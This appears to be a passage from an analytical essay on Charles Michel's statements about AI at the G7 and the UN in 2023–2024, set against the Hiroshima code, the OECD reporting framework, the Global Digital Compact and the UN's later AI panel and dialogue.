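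In its passage on AI, the leaders kept the basic compromise from Hiroshima, promising to step up efforts to make their governance approaches interoperable while recognising that these might differ. They also wanted closer cooperation between their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. That cooperation depended on governments continuing to agree on what the institutes were for. Within about a year Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

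The leaders asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work, which the ministers adopted in Cagliari that September. The plan was meant to help workers retrain, protect their rights and address risks to the labour market. On military AI, the leaders saw a need for a framework for responsible development and use, and encouraged more countries to endorse existing political declarations. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the G7 text, though weak, addresses uses of AI that the EU's own law does not.

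The leaders looked forward to a trial of a reporting framework for the code, which the OECD was helping to develop. They also planned a brand to identify the companies that took part. In *The Apulia Summit's Strong Performance*, Kirton (2024) credited the summit with "substantial progress" on AI, a weaker rating than he gave the leaders' performance on Ukraine ("very strong") and the Indo-Pacific ("strong").

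Michel did not mention AI in his remarks on arriving, published by Insight EU Monitoring (2024). He said the leaders would address "four important challenges", which were Ukraine, the Middle East, migration and Africa. The closest he came to AI was to say that Africa needed investment in telecoms and digital technology. His four challenges match the topics of four of the six sessions, leaving out the session on the Indo-Pacific and economic security and the one that included AI. The Commission has most of the EU's powers over AI and economic security, so the omission may reflect how the two presidents divided their work.

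Michel's essay for the Apulia summit, "Forging a new era of cooperation", in The Global Governance Project's *G7 Italy* (2024), mentions AI once. He lists "the explosive rise of artificial intelligence" among the world's large problems, between the climate emergency and autocrats who try to redraw borders by force, but proposes no response to it. The three priorities he set for the G7 were energy, food and health in Africa.

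Trudeau wrote much more about AI in the same magazine, and wanted countries to write "the rules of the road" together. Von der Leyen's page, an extract from a speech on the economy, does not mention AI, although she was more closely involved in the Hiroshima AI Process than Michel. One page in a summit magazine is therefore a poor measure of a leader's interest. However, Michel did not discuss the G7's work on AI in either of his two essays or in his remarks in Apulia.

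### What a voluntary code can do

One argument for the code is that G7 governments finished it within five months of the mandate, while the AI Act took three years from proposal to final approval and its rules for high-risk systems still do not apply. Countries can also join without changing their laws. When Japan launched a Friends Group for the process in May 2024, 49 countries and regions took part. A treaty with that many parties would have taken years to negotiate, and the United States might well have stayed out. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2023), which had its own project on aligning digital rules, called the process "a crucial starting point" for policy discussions on generative AI.

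The G7 wrote the code quickly, partly because little in it was new. In July 2023 leading American developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and develop watermarks. The G7 usefully spread these ideas to more countries, but it is hard to name anything OpenAI or Google did that they would not have done without the Hiroshima process.

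Developers had no common way to show that they were applying the code until February 2025, when the OECD launched the reporting framework. It is a seven-part questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security, governance and content labelling. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the replies without checking whether they are true.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a large group of Japanese companies, among them Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. This is a respectable turnout for a voluntary exercise, since it includes several of the companies with the most important models. But no leading Chinese developer took part, and companies with something to hide can choose not to report.

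The replies are still useful because they let outsiders compare companies' answers to the same questions and notice what one company leaves out. The OECD's review of the replies that September found that watermarks and similar tools were at an early stage and used mostly by some large technology companies. The reports can also have consequences, since a false public statement can damage a company and, in some countries, expose it to legal action for misleading consumers or investors.

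In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Because the Act is binding, Meta must still obey it and show in some other way that it does. A developer that ignores the Hiroshima code does not have to explain why to anyone, unless a national law happens to require the same thing.

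The AI Act does not treat a report under the OECD framework as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. A developer can reuse material from the report but still has to satisfy the AI Office separately. The case for interoperability would be stronger if a regulator accepted such reports as evidence, because companies would save work by taking part and the systems would be connected in practice.

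The G7's attention has also shifted. At Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, the leaders' statement on AI was mostly about getting governments and smaller companies to use the technology. This shift weakens a voluntary code more than a law, because companies follow a code mainly under pressure from governments. Laws can be weakened too, as the EU's 2026 delays to the AI Act show, but lawmakers had to vote for those delays, while a code can lose its force without any formal decision.

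## What Michel told the United Nations about AI in 2023 and 2024

Michel put his name to joint texts at the G7, but at the United Nations he gave his own speeches. Each September, national leaders speak in the general debate of the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The EU is only an observer, but a 2011 resolution lets its representatives speak in the debate. Michel's 2024 speech was his tenth in a row. He gave the first in 2015 as Belgium's prime minister.

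### The nuclear comparison of 2023

Michel devoted one sentence to AI in his United Nations speech on 21 September 2023. In the French text, *Rétablissons la confiance*, Michel (2023) likened AI to the frantic race for nuclear weapons in the last century and wrote that AI was becoming a field of geopolitical competition, especially in the military domain.

Michel worded this slightly differently in the hall. The verbatim record is document A/78/PV.8 in the United Nations' *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2023), and the website un.koenvangilst.nl reproduces the speech in English. In that version, the comparison begins "A little like", and "artificial intelligence" is now "generative artificial intelligence", the kind that produces text or images. The addition was topical, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, but it made the sentence less accurate, because armed forces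 at the time used AI mostly to recognise targets, steer drones and sift surveillance data, and little of that depended on generative models.

The sentence comes from a passage about the danger of a world split into two camps, where Michel used AI as an example of rivalry between great powers. He had just complained that countries were under pressure to take sides, and he next quoted Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general of the 1950s, who said that the UN existed to save people from hell, not to bring them to heaven. Michel went on to discuss Ukraine, climate, debt and UN reform. He did not call for rules on AI in either version of the speech.

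The arms race comparison describes governments' motives well. In an arms race, each side builds weapons it might prefer to do without because it expects the other to build them, and stopping alone looks dangerous. The comparison is less helpful on how to control AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count missiles, but anyone with a copy of a model and enough computing power can run it, and a hospital and an army may use the same model. Specialised chips are probably the closest equivalent to uranium, since very few factories make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide.

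Michel did not mention that the nuclear race also led to institutions. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and its inspectors now check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Two days before Michel spoke, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named the IAEA as one possible model for a new body on AI (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly*). His other examples were the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards that governments then apply, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research but cannot impose rules.

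These would be very different bodies, and Guterres left the choice to the member states. He was more definite about weapons. In July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain convened, he asked for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal weapons that work without human control (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). In September he again called for "new governance frameworks" for such threats, in a passage collected by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Michel shared the worry about military AI but did not take up the request for a ban.

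Other governments also said more than Michel did. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a compilation of that week's remarks, places Israel and the United Kingdom among those who wanted serious global action, and calls Malta's attitude completely dismissive. The British speaker, deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden, warned about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. Michel's sentence was about the danger of governments using AI against one another. Restraint between states is a response to that danger, but addressing misalignment also requires rules for developers, because a misaligned system could do harm even if every government behaved well. The EU was then writing such rules into the AI Act, so Michel could have mentioned them while staying within EU policy.

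### The Summit of the Future

The UN held a separate summit on 22 and 23 September 2024 to agree a programme for reforming international cooperation. Its main text was the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations as annexes (United Nations, *General Assembly, Seventy-ninth session, 3rd plenary meeting*, 2024). The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council stayed away, according to Anghel's European Parliament briefing *Summit of the Future* (2024).

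The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. On AI, governments promised to set up an international scientific panel to assess risks and opportunities, and to begin a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the UN. They also agreed to consider ways of paying for training and computing capacity in poorer countries. They did not agree to inspections or to limits on what anyone may build, but they decided for the first time to create standing UN bodies for AI. Sweden, an EU country, and Zambia led the negotiations.

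Michel spoke on the day the summit adopted the texts. In the version of his speech that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished from the European Council, he mentions neither AI nor the Compact. He thanked the negotiators and praised the Pact as a catalyst for development goals, human rights, gender equality and protection of the planet. Most of the speech was about money, including debt relief and development aid. He said that if the other G7 members gave as generously as the EU, they would provide another $100 billion a year.

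Michel did not mention global AI governance, although he made quite detailed points about aid budgets. In his defence, speakers had only a few minutes, and his praise for the Pact also covered the Compact, which was part of it. Still, this was the obvious day to mention AI governance if it had been one of his causes.

Michel also overstated the agreement. He said that 193 countries had "signed up to the Pact", and Agence Europe's *EU backs 'Pact for the Future'* repeated the figure. No country signed the Pact, because it is a General Assembly resolution. Russia had proposed a last-minute amendment with Belarus and Nicaragua, and the Assembly voted by 143 to 7 not to consider it. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening & Plenary segment* (2024), the Russian delegate announced beforehand that, without the amendment, Russia would distance itself from the consensus and from the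 Compact. He called the Pact "simply a declaration, and quite a vague one". The delegate had an interest in belittling the Pact, but he was right that it creates no legal obligations.

### The argument of 26 September 2024

Four days later, in the general debate, Michel made his fullest statement on AI at the UN. The United Nations' *Discours UNGA* (2024), the French text on its website, is a draft from 5:30 the previous afternoon with editing notes still in it. Where Michel warns that a third world war is possible but must be avoided, someone with the initials "jk" asks whether that really needs saying. In its account of the speech, *“A Third World War is possible”, says Charles Michel*, the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC) quotes the passage without the words about avoiding such a war.

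The AI passage also changed from the draft. After the sentence on managing AI worldwide, UNRIC quotes Michel as adding that the EU supported the secretary-general's efforts "in this direction". That addition is the closest he came to backing a particular plan.

Michel began by discussing freedom. According to the draft, nobody is free in a world that reduces people to their personal data and treats them as targets for advertising or for surveillance and manipulation. In 2020 he had described these two dangers as the American and Chinese models, but this time he did not name the countries.

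But Michel also argued that AI is an extraordinary engine of progress, provided that it serves humanity and freedom. He again compared data to natural resources.

Michel then called data and AI "instruments of power, and even of economic and political subjugation and dominance", and said they were now weapons of war too. In 2023 he had described a contest between states over AI. This time he also described what the winner might do with it, both to its own citizens and to other countries.

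From this he concluded that "we need to manage this progress on a global scale". The English is a little weaker than the draft, which uses the French verb *encadrer*, to put a frame around something, a word French politicians commonly use for regulation. The draft also says that technological competition is healthy because it encourages progress, but that it should take place under commonly accepted rules of fair play and alongside a global dialogue. It cites the G7 and recent work on the Pact with the G77, a large group of developing countries, as examples of the EU's part in this dialogue.

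The dialogue was to include China. In one passage of the draft, Michel calls China an indispensable partner on global problems, asks it not to support Russia's war, and says that the EU wants to rebalance trade and diversify its supplies. He was right to want China included, since rules that left out one of the two leading AI powers would do little about the rivalry he feared. He argued for dialogue with China again in 2026, as a private citizen.

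Michel's argument is weakest where it moves from AI's power to the need for worldwide rules. He raised three problems that need different remedies. A country or bloc can protect its citizens' data largely by itself, as the EU has done with the GDPR. Fair competition is usually a matter for trade agreements, and "fair play" is a common phrase in disputes over subsidies and market access. Only weapons clearly require an agreement among rivals, because a country that disarms alone may put itself at risk. So the case for global rules is strongest on military AI, where governments are least willing to accept them. Michel did not say which of the three problems he had in mind, and listeners from Beijing, Washington and Nairobi could all have agreed with him while wanting quite different things.

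### Compared with the pandemic treaty

Michel was much more specific about pandemics than about AI. In 2020 he and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), proposed an international pandemic treaty. In his 2023 speech he asked for a "legally binding instrument", said it should be negotiated at the WHO and urged governments to finish by May 2024. According to the 2024 draft, lobbies and national selfishness are blocking the sharing of vaccines, and it is time to conclude. For AI he named no treaty, host organisation, deadline or means of enforcement.

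The pandemic treaty also shows how long such a campaign takes. Governments missed the May 2024 deadline and adopted the agreement a year later, after Michel had left office. Even then, they postponed the disputed rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

A defender of Michel could answer that he spoke for 27 governments, which had agreed on a law for their own market but not on a world AI agency. He had even less freedom to make proposals on weapons, because the EU treaties leave national security solely to each member state, and the members disagreed about autonomous weapons. Austria campaigned for a treaty, while France was more cautious. Announcing a plan without the members' support might have embarrassed the EU and achieved nothing.

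This explains a good deal, but Michel was willing to get ahead of the governments on other subjects. He proposed the pandemic treaty months before EU leaders endorsed it in February 2021. In 2023 he called for an amendment to the UN Charter and, speaking for himself ("I believe"), suggested combining majority decisions in the Security Council with a more limited veto, although France has a veto there. He also asked for an international disaster fund and announced that he would propose a summit of regional organisations. His caution on AI therefore seems to reflect his priorities more than the limits of his mandate.

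He could also have been more specific without risk. The AI Act had come into force eight weeks before the 2024 speech, and the Compact was four days old, but he mentions neither in connection with AI in the draft or in UNRIC's account. His sentence about Guterres partly makes up for this. A week before the speech, an advisory body appointed by Guterres had published its final report, which recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a fund, among other measures, but not an agency for the time being. If Michel meant these efforts, he was endorsing a modest programme that governments had already accepted in part through the Compact.

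Michel's hopes for the UN are also in some tension with his opinion of it. In the 2024 speech he said the Security Council was "no longer effective" and "increasingly resembles one of the living dead". His views are consistent, because the secretary-general and the General Assembly can organise research and talks without the Council. But neither can compel a government to do anything. The Council can impose binding sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

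An agency modelled on the IAEA would have the same problem. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its commitments, it reports the case to the Security Council, where the veto applies. Michel's proposals for reforming the Council, such as permanent seats for Africa and Latin America and a regular consultative voice for regional organisations, would make it more representative. But a leading AI power could still block action against itself unless governments also limited the veto, as he had asked in 2023. Limiting the veto may therefore be his most relevant proposal at the UN for AI, although he did not mention AI when he made it.

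### What came of the Compact

The General Assembly agreed on the terms of the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. It resembles the IPCC more than it does Guterres's other two models. The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, and the Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

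The UN launched the dialogue on 25 September 2025. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) grouped AI with the printing press and the internet, and said changes that once took centuries now happened in months. Baiba Braže, Latvia's foreign minister, spoke for the EU and called the event a milestone, according to the European Union's *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025).

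The Assembly's mandates for both bodies exclude military AI, which Michel had stressed in 2023 and raised again in 2024. Work on that subject has moved more slowly. In the Pact, governments promised to keep assessing the risks of military AI, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, that asked Guterres to collect countries' views.

The Security Council debated AI again in September 2025, with South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in the chair. Heise online's *UN Security Council* reported that António Costa, Michel's successor, speaking for the EU, called for global guidelines on AI to protect peace and security and named the risks as "miscalculation, escalation, and proliferation". These terms come from nuclear strategy, so Costa was in effect continuing Michel's 2023 comparison. Unlike Michel, he specified the dangers he meant and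 devoted his whole speech to AI.

Members also disagreed in the debate over whether governance should be central or left to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected any central control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, but the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2. Despite the lopsided vote, the American opposition matters because so many of the leading developers are American.

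On 19 June 2026, almost 21 months after the Compact, the panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly. In the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), diplomat Daphné Barbotte congratulated them on their appointment and said the EU looked forward to their first report.
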